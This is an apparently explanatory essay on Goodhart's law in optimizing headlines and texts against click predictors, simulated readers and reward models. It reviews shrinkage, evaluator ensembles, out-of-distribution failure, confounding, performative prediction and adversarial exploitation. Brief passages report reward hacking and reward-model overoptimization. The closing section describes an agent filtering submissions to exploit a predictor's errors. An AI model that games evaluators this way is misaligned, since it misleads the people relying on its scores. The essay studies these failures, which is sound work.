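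If every prediction shrinks by the same factor, the site gets a more accurate forecast but still chooses the same headline. Shrinkage changes the choice only when some predictions are more reliable than others. *SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to tested variants of a prompt, pulling imprecise measurements most of the way to the average and leaving precise ones nearly unchanged. True differences between its variants had a standard deviation of 1.88%, against a typical measurement error of 3.05%, so k was only about 0.28. A variant that appeared to improve results by 5% would have had an expected improvement of about 2%.

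In special cases, the gain can be much larger. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a measure that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. A measurement of 10.4 almost certainly means a true value of 0.4, and a measurement of −8.5 means a true value of 1.5. Someone who knows how the errors work will therefore choose the second option, despite its much lower measurement.

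The need for that knowledge is also the method's weak point. Demski and Garrabrant caution that the full Bayesian calculation is often infeasible, and that its result can be trusted only if its assumptions allow for the truth. In the heavy-tailed example, a line fitted to ordinary texts would give a k of 0.57. For a text with a predicted score of 20, that line would forecast an actual response more than 10 above average, but the true figure is about 0.2.

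### Averaging simulated readers

Reducing the error itself improves the choice as well as the forecast. When a language model plays the reader, its answers vary from one run to the next, so a developer can ask many times and average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and an individual part. For J judges,

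Var(average error) = Var(shared part) + Var(individual part) / J

Averaging over more simulated readers shrinks only the individual part of their error, not the part they share. Suppose that half of the error variance in the first example is shared. With one simulated reader, best-of-100 gives an actual response of 1.77. Four readers raise this to 1.97, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 2.05, compared with 2.51 for a perfect model. In Afrin and Shihab's terms, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

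This limits designs like El and Zou's, in which one language model plays twenty customers. If that model overrates question marks, most of its personas probably will too, so their agreement is no evidence against such an error. If ten simulated readers all give a headline 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all ten overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases cannot be told apart from the scores alone, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality. Noise in that measure would look like an error shared by all the simulated readers, and Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent measures to remove it.

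Models in an ensemble share less of their error when they are trained separately. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five separate fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time on summarization and on helpfulness. Ensembles across pretraining runs resisted over-optimization better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But all the models had learned some of the same errors. Optimizing for factual accuracy still produced summaries that were too short, and optimizing for helpfulness still produced formulaic answers.

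### Retesting the winner on fresh readers

A site can also show the winning headline to people whose clicks played no part in choosing it. Their click rate is an unbiased estimate of V, however the model's errors are distributed.

A second reader model is no substitute for real people, even if it is trained on separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates matching refugees to cities when no method can beat random assignment. Evaluation with predictive models still showed employment gains of around 60%. The paper also shows theoretically that separate training data do not solve this problem, because two models can be wrong in the same direction, for instance by pulling predictions towards zero where data are scarce.

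Testing on fresh data removes the bias but not the noise. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and the current instructions on 64 unused items eliminated the average overstatement of progress, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Reusing the same test items throughout the process inflated the final score by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

If a site retests several finalists and publishes the one with the most clicks, that headline's observed click rate will again tend to be too high, though by less than before. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared ways to correct for this in randomized tests and found that none was best for every purpose. To choose a headline, the site should take the one with the highest observed rate, because that uses all the data. A correction helps forecast the chosen headline's clicks when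 the finalists are similar, but it also makes the estimate noisier, which can leave the site unable to tell whether the new headline beats the old one.

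## Extremal Goodhart: optimized text leaves the data the reader model learned from

A reader model that predicts the average response to ordinary texts almost perfectly can still fail badly on optimized texts, even when there is no random error.

### A model too simple, and a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but the learned version is too simple and fits only the range in the data. In a change of regime, the relation changes beyond some point, so even a model that is exactly right about ordinary cases is wrong there. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

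To see how model insufficiency works, let x be a text's average number of emphatic words per paragraph, and suppose that the average response is

V = x − 0.1x²

A little emphasis helps, five words per paragraph work best, and at ten the benefit is gone. The training texts range evenly from 0 to 2. The straight line that fits them best is

U = 0.067 + 0.8x

On the training texts, this line errs by at most 0.07 and explains 99.6% of the variation in V. Further out, it fails.

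| Emphatic words per paragraph | Predicted response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 6.47 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 8.07 | 0 |
| 12 | 9.67 | −2.40 |

An optimizer using this line always adds another emphatic word. Up to five such words, readers respond better, though by less than predicted. After that, each extra word lowers the actual response while the predicted response keeps rising.

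As an example of a change of regime, suppose the texts are emails and a spam filter discards any with more than three emphatic words per paragraph. No training email came near that limit. Even a site that had learned the correct curve would write emails with five emphatic words per paragraph, and the filter would discard them before anyone saw them.

### How this differs from selecting noise

More data of the same kind reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the error from fitting a straight line. With a million more texts between 0 and 2, the prediction at x = 10 would still be about 8.07.

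A more flexible model could learn the curve from the same range, but it would need a lot of data. If measured responses to individual texts scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1, a quadratic fitted to 1,000 training texts would typically miss the response at x = 10 by about 8.6, which is no better than the straight line. With 100,000 texts, the typical error would be 0.9. That accuracy depends on the true relation being quadratic, and the fitted curve still would not reveal the spam filter.

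Most remedies for regressional Goodhart do not help either. Averaging many simulated readers changes nothing if they all learned the same line. Shrinkage changes nothing because its factor k, estimated on ordinary texts, would be 1. Retesting the winning text on real readers does expose the error.

Readers' actual response can also fall below its starting level, which errors independent of that response cannot cause. In this example, the average training text gets an actual response of 0.87, and a text with ten emphatic words per paragraph gets 0.

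How far a site moves along the curve depends on its method. Best-of-n can return only texts that the language model writes. If that model never writes more than two emphatic words per paragraph, the site will never get more than two, however many candidates it draws, and the reader model's prediction will be nearly right. A program that edits the text directly to raise the score can reach ten emphatic words per paragraph.

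### Driving and suppressing the language network

Two groups of neuroscientists have optimized text against models of brain response and then measured the response in people. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, studied the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers fitted a regression to these data to predict the network's average response from the internal activations of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. On sentences outside the training data, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the measured responses. Measurement noise limited any model to about 0.56.

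The researchers then searched about 1.8 million sentences from books, web pages and transcripts. They chose 250 "drive" sentences with very high predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," and 250 "suppress" sentences with very low ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch." The search kept about one sentence in a thousand in each direction. People removed 838 of the 1,841 drive candidates by hand, for reasons such as offensive content or a foreign language, so the scanner results do not cover everything the model scored highly.

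In an exploratory second method, a program followed the gradient of the predicted response to replace a few words in a random sentence. It turned "Create holiday cards, gifts and decorations." into "Create obesity massacre, false and Ok.", which raised the predicted response from −0.06 to 0.83. No training sentence had a prediction above 0.54.

New participants read the resulting sentences along with ordinary ones.

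| Method and presentation | Drive sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Suppress sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Search, all sentences mixed (3 people) | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Search, sentences grouped by type (4 people) | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Word replacement, all sentences mixed (2 people) | +57% | +19.5% (not significant) |

The searched sentences raised and lowered responses as intended, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how the experiment presented them. The model also remained accurate on them. Across ordinary and searched sentences together, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.43, compared with 0.30 for ordinary sentences alone. Some of that increase reflects the wider spread of responses. As a share of the highest correlation possible given the noise, accuracy fell slightly, from 77% to 69%.

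Word replacement did worse, with a correlation of only 0.22 over all sentences, and its suppress sentences failed. Tuckute and colleagues think the most likely reason is that many of the new strings resembled lists of unconnected words, which the model had never seen in training. Weak optimization may also have contributed, since the program had trouble lowering the prediction at all. Its suppress sentences only needed a predicted response below −0.06, compared with −0.34 for those from the search.

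The sentence ratings showed a curve much like the one for emphatic words. Among ordinary sentences, less grammatical and less plausible ones tended to produce a stronger response. Over the full range, however, the response was strongest in the middle, for sentences that were odd but still recognizable as language. Making a sentence steadily less grammatical will therefore raise the response at first and then lower it.

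### Stories written from explanations

The second group aimed at much smaller targets, single voxels, which are small cubes of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain responses of three people listening to 20 hours of stories, then trained a model for each voxel. For each chosen voxel, they found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses, and a language model summarized these in a brief explanation such as "food preparation". A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph centred on one explanation. Of 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph based on their own explanation than to the others, and the average difference across all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations.

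The predictions were much too high even for these readable stories. For the participant with the most data, the average predicted increase was 1.49 standard deviations, and the actual increase was 0.26. Some predictions exceeded 10 standard deviations, while real responses in a single session reached about 4. Antonello and colleagues attribute such extremes to paragraphs so full of one theme that they took the model partly outside its training data. Some of the shortfall is probably regressional, because the explanations came from the phrases with the highest predictions. The predictions were still useful for ranking voxels, because those with larger predicted increases tended to show larger actual ones (correlation 0.67).

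Text decoded directly from the model did worse. A search algorithm looked for the words most likely to have produced a target checkerboard pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex, and ChatGPT made the result more coherent. The resulting stories were hard to follow and did not reliably produce the pattern. The model also predicted responses to them far less accurately than responses to the stories written from explanations.

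### What the contrast supports

Both experiments suggest that predictions get worse on text unlike the training data. The evidence from Tuckute and colleagues is easier to interpret, because both methods used the same model and aimed at the same response. But only two people read the sentences made by word replacement. In the other experiment, the two methods had different targets, and the brain may be unable to produce a checkerboard pattern. The decoding test also used only two stories and one participant.

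Success seems to depend on whether the training data covered the features that determine the response. Neither experiment shows that natural text is safe and generated text is not, since a language model wrote the successful stories and many of the successful drive sentences were strange. The experiments also did not increase optimization strength in steps, so they cannot show at what strength prediction fails.

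### Staying near ordinary text

The simplest remedy is to keep optimized texts close to the base distribution, for example with a KL penalty. In the emphatic-words example, a site that never exceeded two emphatic words per paragraph would get a response of 1.6, with almost no prediction error, but it would miss the 2.5 available at five. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes this objection to methods that constrain the whole distribution of outputs. Such methods penalize every unusual answer equally, including those that are unusual because they are better.

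Staying close to the base distribution also helps only if the reader model's training data cover that distribution. Upworthy's old headlines may not cover even the first drafts that a current language model writes.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models trained first on fixed data and then on their own outputs. Keeping a model closer to its starting version in the first stage could worsen reward hacking (high scores without real quality) in the second.

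### Detecting unfamiliar text

A more selective remedy is to lower the score only when a text looks unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a second network, which learns to reproduce the scoring model's internal features on ordinary answers. The method treats this network's error on a new answer as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtracts a multiple of it from the score. The researchers trained the second network using one set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested the method on answers from a small Llama model. The table gives the share of correct answers under best-of-512.

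| How the winner was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Least unfamiliar, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped, but choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the score did almost as well on the first set and better on the other two. Ordinary answers may often be right when a problem has one correct answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to picking the most ordinary of a hundred headlines, so the result may not carry over to reader models.

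Detectors can also miss unfamiliar text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a model on familiar data does not push it to learn the features that would set unfamiliar data apart. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. Detection was barely better than chance, because the classifier had learned nothing that distinguished dogs from cats. In a language test, a model classified the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, methods based on its uncertainty also accepted more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, but training a click predictor likewise does not push it to learn features that never affected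 clicks in its data.

A detector can also reject unusual text for which the model's predictions are still useful. Many of Tuckute and colleagues' drive sentences were of this kind, and a strict filter would have discarded some of the most effective ones.

### How far to trust uncertainty estimates

A developer can also measure how uncertain the prediction is, rather than how unfamiliar the text is. A common method is to train several reader models and lower the score where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three existing rules: use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. It proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution.

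These estimates depend on which alternatives the models include. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to 10,000 texts in the emphatic-words example. The usual 95% interval for the average response at x = 10 runs from about 7.8 to 8.4, although the true value is 0. More data would narrow the interval without correcting it. A quadratic model would give a standard error of about 2.7 at the same point, which is a much more useful warning. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a classifier. As training data increased, the estimated uncertainty about its parameters shrank and became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

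Evidence is mixed on how well disagreement between models predicts their errors. Antonello and colleagues built two models of each voxel, each from a different language model, and found that the stories worked better where the two agreed. But Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's actual error.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score a prediction interval guaranteed to contain the true value a stated share of the time. Such guarantees, called conformal, normally require new texts to come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. Optimization breaks that condition and can favour the texts whose intervals are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates, by design tests them without optimizing against the reward model, so it can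 show which estimates work on its test data but not which would remain reliable under optimization.

### Collecting new reader data

The most direct remedy is to show optimized texts to real readers and add their responses to the training data. A little of this data can be more useful than a much larger amount of ordinary data. In the example, 100 texts with ten emphatic words per paragraph would be enough to estimate the average response at that level to within about 0.1. Reaching the same precision from texts with 0 to 2 emphatic words per paragraph would take about 7.3 million texts, and the site would have to know that the curve is quadratic.

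Retraining on new data does not fix the problem if the model is still too simple. If the site retrained its straight line on equal numbers of old texts and texts with ten emphatic words per paragraph, the line would slope downwards. The site would then remove all emphasis and get a response of 0, down from the 1.6 it got with two emphatic words per paragraph.

This remedy also takes time and exposes some readers to bad texts. It may need several rounds, because optimizing against the retrained model can produce a new kind of text that the model was not trained on. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee for a search that adapts to earlier scores holds only if the errors stay well calibrated at every step, given everything the search has already tried, and good calibration in one round does not establish this for the next.

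Choosing which texts to test is also difficult. In Gleave and Irving's study, choosing examples by disagreement between models worked no better than choosing at random. A random sample of optimized texts is therefore a reasonable start, provided it includes some from earlier stages of optimization. Testing only the final text would show a site that ten emphatic words fail. It would also need to test texts with three, five and seven to find that five works best.

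## Causal Goodhart: changing what goes along with a response does not produce it

A reader model learns from texts that people wrote for their own reasons, but an optimizer changes texts to raise the model's score. Including more information tends to make an article longer, and readers tend to approve of informative articles, so the model can predict approval fairly well from length. If an editor pads an article with repetition, the predicted approval rises but the actual approval does not, because the article is no more informative.

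### Choosing long articles and making articles long

Suppose that informativeness has mean 0 and variance 1 across articles, and that the actual response V equals it. An article's length is its informativeness plus its wordiness, which is independent and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from length alone is then

U = length / 2

This prediction has a correlation of 0.71 with V, the same as the noisy reader model with normal errors. Whether it is useful depends on how the site gets its long articles.

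| What the site does | Predicted response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the longest of 100 articles by human writers | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Pads an average article to the same length | 1.77 | 0 |
| Picks the longest of 100 machine drafts that differ only in wordiness | 1.25 | 0 |

Picking works with the human writers because their longer articles are more informative on average. It fails with the machine drafts, so best-of-n does not by itself prevent causal Goodhart. Its success depends on length varying among the candidates for the same reasons as in the training data.

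Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by where someone intervenes. In metric manipulation, the intervention changes only the measure, as padding does. In an intermediary intervention, it changes a step between the goal and the measure. For example, readers who find an article useful tend to press the share button, which raises the share count. If the site makes people share an article before they can read the rest, the count goes up but no longer reflects usefulness.

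In a shared cause intervention, someone changes the common cause of the goal and the measure. For example, a site might pay its writers to make every article as informative as possible. Approval rises, which is good at first, but the articles now differ less in informativeness, so length becomes a worse guide to which ones readers will like. If the variance of informativeness falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation between length and approval falls from 0.71 to 0.30.

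Causal Goodhart requires more than a mistaken causal belief. A site that wrongly thinks length itself wins approval still gets the 1.77 if all it does is pick the longest human articles. Manheim and Garrabrant class errors from such selection as regressional or extremal.

### What a randomized test of whole texts establishes

A randomized headline test measures the effect of the whole headline, apart from noise. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* notes that there are no reliable statistics on who Upworthy's readers were, but that random assignment keeps their characteristics from biasing the comparison.

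Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, set out three conditions for learning better texts from past records:

- Consistency: the recorded response to a text is the response that showing the text produces.
- Ignorability: among readers in the same recorded context, which text someone saw is unrelated to how they would respond to any text.
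- Overlap: the old system sometimes showed the texts that the new one would choose.

Randomization guarantees ignorability but not overlap. As Schweisthal and colleagues point out, a system that writes texts covers only a tiny fraction of the possible texts in each context. A model trained on randomized headlines can still be wrong about a new headline because of noise or missing coverage. A model trained on a confounded log can be wrong even about texts that appear in the log thousands of times, and more data of the same kind will not help.

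Randomized headline tests still allow three other kinds of causal error. Someone may credit a headline's success to the wrong feature, the publisher may want something other than clicks, or readers may respond differently once a style becomes widespread.

### Logs of who saw what

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, illustrates confounding with rental listings. Titles containing "affordable" may go along with more bookings only because cheap homes get more bookings. A model fine-tuned on these records might title a luxury riverside property "Affordable log chalet".

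Loghmani used answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, to test whether a language model would pick up a cue like this. Monday's answers score higher than Friday's. Scores and view counts for questions follow a similar weekly pattern, so the difference is probably due to more people visiting early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, then trained models on the altered data. Voters never saw the phrase, so it cannot have raised the scores.

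| Model | New answers containing "Happy" | New answers containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained to imitate the answers | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The imitating model used "Happy" in about one answer in seven, as in the data, and the last model used it more often. The last model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reader model. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, by Le, Nguyen and colleagues, shows that even without one, DPO inherits bias from confounders such as topic, style and users' objectives.

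Logs can still be useful. Loghmani simulated a log by keeping one random headline from each Upworthy test. A model trained on these headlines ranked the winner of a new test above the loser 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a model trained on the randomized comparisons. Part of the gap may be due to having less data, since the simulated log contained about 26% of the headlines.

Loghmani also found that validation on held-out log data can select the wrong model. The models were trained with a penalty on large weights, which discourages fitting every pattern. A penalty strength of 18,000 gave the best predictions on held-out log data, but 50,000 was best for picking winners in randomized tests. Held-out log data contain the same confounding as the training data, so a model can score better on them by learning, say, which months had high click rates.

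A site that knows the confounder can try to subtract its effect before training. Loghmani tested this in a simulation with sports headlines, where engagement depended on a headline's positive sentiment and on the team's popularity. In the harder version, gloomy stories were more popular, which almost exactly cancelled the benefit of positive sentiment. Reinforcement learning on raw engagement produced an average sentiment of 0.49, compared with 0.48 for imitation, and nearly doubled mentions of the popular East Coast teams. Also giving the reward model the popularity figures barely helped. Subtracting the estimated effect of popularity raised sentiment to 0.85, close to the 0.92 from training on sentiment directly. But Loghmani could measure the confounder because it was built into the simulation, and a real site may not know what to subtract.

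Readers can be the confounder. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists user-specific factors among the persistent problems of reward models. In confounded data, some hateful texts may have positive responses, and *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) warns that a language model trained on such data may not fully unlearn hate speech.

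### Crediting a single feature

A randomized test can show that one headline beat another, but not why. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, describes two headlines Upworthy tested for an article on the death penalty. One about its cost got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions, and one about the execution of innocent people got 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the 38% higher click rate to framing. But the winner was also longer and contained a question, and either could have helped or hurt. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about seven clicks at these numbers, so the wording may have had no effect.

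Pooling thousands of tests removes most of the noise but not the ambiguity. *Negativity drives online news consumption* used 22,743 of the tests to study negative words. Upworthy replied that a negative word does not automatically make a headline negative, and that the changes in clicks were modest. An editor who adds negative words to a cheerful headline may therefore not get the same effect as in the data.

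Schweisthal and colleagues give this gap an exact form. Their method sorts texts into a small number of groups, such as styles, and learns which group works best in each context. If a new writer or editor then supplies texts from the chosen group, the response can differ from the one in the data by

average response to the new texts in the group − average response to the original writer's texts in the group

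For routine stories relabelled "exclusive", this difference would probably be negative. Schweisthal and colleagues avoid it by drawing texts from the original writer until one belongs to the chosen group, and they prove that the difference is zero with unlimited draws. This method can use only texts that the original writer would produce. To learn what adding a word does, a site has to test pairs of headlines that are identical except for that word.

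### Why "shocking" spread

Even randomized data can lead a model to overuse a cue. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026), in *Why it Works*, propose training language models on tested explanations of what attracts readers as well as on results. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes the method and its results on 23,437 A/B-tested headlines. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, made the language more hyperbolic and narrowed the vocabulary. Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

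In the proposed method, a language model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and suggests why the winners won. Its hypotheses include curiosity gaps (headlines that withhold a key fact), a focus on a protagonist, and details relevant to the audience. The researchers keep a hypothesis only if it improves generated headlines across the whole training set, and a search then picks the best combination. The language model receives these hypotheses during fine-tuning. The usual DPO setting limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and the hypotheses influence the direction.

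Human evaluators preferred the guided version's headlines 38% of the time and the standard version's 31.5% (p < 0.001), and chose neither about 30% of the time. The guided version also used less clickbait and hyperbole and kept a richer vocabulary, although the method did not target any of these. The gains were largest when training data were scarce. But preferring a headline is different from clicking on it, so this result does not establish which version would get more clicks.

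The spread of "shocking" has two plausible explanations. The word may not attract clicks itself, but may have appeared in headlines that won for other reasons, such as a surprising fact it introduced. A more exciting topic can't be the reason, because the headlines in each test belonged to the same article. Or the word may attract clicks when it is rare and become less effective through overuse.

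Another study of Upworthy's tests, *When curiosity gaps backfire*, makes overuse plausible. It found that clicks peaked when headlines were neither too vague nor too concrete, and only 8.7% of the headlines were vague enough to benefit from becoming more concrete. So a real cue can help only within a limited range. But concreteness is a matter of degree within one headline, while "shocking" is either present or absent and would be overused across many headlines. Each Upworthy test compared a few headlines for one article, so none could show how readers respond when nearly half of all headlines contain the word.

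The rise to 43.7% does not show which explanation is right, because an optimizer may use a word very often even if the word has only a small advantage. The researchers also penalized clickbait directly, but this did not improve all their measures at once. That suggests overused words were not the only problem, which slightly favours the useless-cue explanation.

An experiment could distinguish a word that never affected clicks from one that lost its effect through overuse. A site would delete the word from a random half of the headlines that contain it, first while the word is rare on the site and again once it is common. Deleting a useless word would make no difference either time, whereas deleting an overused one would reduce clicks only while the word was rare. At a click rate of 1%, reliably detecting a 10% relative effect would take about 160,000 impressions per version, or only about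 50 pairs of headlines at Upworthy's typical 3,200 impressions per headline.

### When one response can stand in for another

Even a perfect model of clicks can mislead a site that wants its readers to learn something. Suppose 1,000 people see a headline that states a research finding. Ten click, and 300 learn the finding from the headline alone. If the headline withholds the finding instead, 20 of the 1,000 click and learn it from the article. Clicks double, but the number of people who learn the finding falls from at least 300 to 20.

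Statisticians call a measurement that stands in for another outcome a surrogate. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when a language model's simulated responses can be a surrogate for human ones in a randomized test. The simulated responses need not match the human ones if two conditions hold:

- Surrogacy: for readers with the same recorded characteristics and the same simulated response, the real response does not depend on which text they saw.
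- Comparability: the relation between simulated and real responses is the same in the new test as in the human data used to learn it, and those data cover the range of the new test.

A site can then use the human data to learn a calibration function, which gives the average real response for each simulated response and type of reader. The estimated effect of a new text is

average calibrated response to the new text − average calibrated response to the old text

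Clicks fail the surrogacy condition in the learning example because, among people who did not click, those who saw the finding in the headline learned more.

Persson and colleagues at Spotify tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline asked a question and the other did not. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten runs, gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Linear calibration raised this to 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods raised it to 0.072 and 0.079. Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap. The remaining difference was within sampling error, but the estimates were still only 62% and 68% of the real effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found a similar weakness in the size of simulated effects.

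Training the simulator on a company's own logs may not help much. Persson and colleagues explain that it will imitate users' ordinary behaviour better, but is unlikely to learn the effects of deliberate changes if the logs contain no record of such changes. The simulation can also introduce confounding of its own. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that changing one detail in a prompt shifts other details that the prompt leaves unspecified. For example, a simulated shopper who sees a higher price might also assume that rival products cost more. Describing the experiment's design in the prompt improved the results for every model they tested.

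Optimization makes both of Persson and colleagues' conditions harder to meet, because each round produces new texts that no human has responded to. They also derived a worst-case limit on the error when the new test falls partly outside the human data, but it was useless in practice. The distributions of early and late Upworthy tests overlapped by only about 18%, and the limit allowed an error of 330 percentage points in the estimated effect. They could tell only from the human data that the actual error was small, at most 0.013 points. It was small because much of the change was a general shift in click rates that affected both kinds of headline equally.

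If the site's goal is long-term learning, the simulated response has to be a surrogate for clicks, and clicks have to be a surrogate for learning. Each of these substitutions needs its own assumptions.

### Readers who change

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the reader model was right about every text. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, people use a correct model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one region slow the wind. Similarly, readers may stop responding to a headline style once they see it everywhere.

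In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a plain headline gets a click rate of 1%, and a headline with "shocking" gets

1% + 0.3 − 0.5s percentage points

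where s is the share of the site's headlines that contain the word. A model trained while the word is rare correctly predicts a gain of 0.3 points. The site therefore puts the word in every headline, and its click rate falls to 0.8%. After retraining on the new responses, the model recommends dropping the word altogether. Readers recover, the word works again, and the cycle repeats.

If the site adjusts s gradually instead, s settles at 60%, where headlines with and without the word have the same click rate. Retraining has made the reader model's predictions accurate, but the site's average click rate is 1%, the same as it would be without the word. A share of 30% would give the highest average, 1.045%.

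Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that update as data arrive. But a stable model is only guaranteed to suit the readers it has produced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) distinguishes a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest prediction error when each model is judged on the data it produces. A model could reach this optimum by making readers more predictable. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) separates learning, which fits the model to people as they are, from steering, which changes people.

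El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated steering with the recommender whose best-scoring version did so badly on its true goal. Each item it recommends is a number, and the user's taste after t items is

taste = (α · original taste + sum of the items seen) / (α + t)

A small α means that recommendations change the user quickly. At each step, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction. The test metric assumed an α of 50, while the true value was 5. After 50 items, the user's original taste had a weight of 9%, but the metric still gave it 50%.

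Even the true goal in this simulation rewards items that match the user's current taste, however far that taste has moved from where it started. A recommender could therefore score well by changing what the user wants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

Upworthy's history suggests that real readers change too. Upworthy says its curiosity-gap headlines were extremely successful "for a hot minute" and that the style became a craze. It also argues that the media landscape changes so quickly that old click data soon becomes obsolete. But Upworthy was defending itself against research on its old headlines, and changes in social media feeds could also explain why their success was brief.

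A site could detect such changes before adopting a style everywhere by randomizing readers instead of headlines. One group would see optimized headlines for several months, and another would see ordinary ones. Comparing them would show whether readers tire of the style or lose trust in the site. It would miss changes that affect both groups, such as those that follow when other publishers copy the style.

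## Adversarial Goodhart: when someone exploits the reader model

Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart can happen without anyone intending them. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever uses the reader model. For example, a contributor who wants publicity for a client might submit headlines that the site's click predictor overrates.

### Hidden selection and paid selection

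Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category into two forms. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal and acts on what it knows about how the site will choose. In a Cobra effect, the site gives the agent a reason to seek a high score by rewarding it. (The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.)

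In their simplest model of misalignment, the agent favours texts with a high value of

agent's goal × prediction error

before the site selects on the predicted response. Suppose an agency supplies all of a site's candidate headlines. Half of its drafts flatter a client and half criticize it, which makes no difference to clicks. As in the earlier example, U = V + Z, where V and Z are independent and normal with variance 1. The agency can tell which drafts the reader model overrates. It submits a flattering draft only if the model overrates it, and a critical draft only if the model underrates it.

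Half of the submissions still criticize the client, so an editor who reads them will see no bias. But the highest-scoring submission is usually overrated. When the site picks the best of 100, the winner flatters the client 99% of the time (n/(n + 1) for n submissions), compared with 50% if the agency had not filtered its drafts. The average actual response is 1.77 with or without the filter, so the site's click figures would not reveal it.

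A Cobra effect could arise if the site pays 100 contributors according to the predicted response to their headlines. A contributor might add a phrase that raises the score without attracting readers, which is causal Goodhart carried out by someone other than the site. Or each contributor might write 100 drafts and submit only the one with the highest score, so that the site unknowingly chooses the best of 10,000 headlines instead of the best of 100. If the reader model's errors are heavy-tailed, this stricter selection can lose most of what milder selection gained.

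### Who the agent could be

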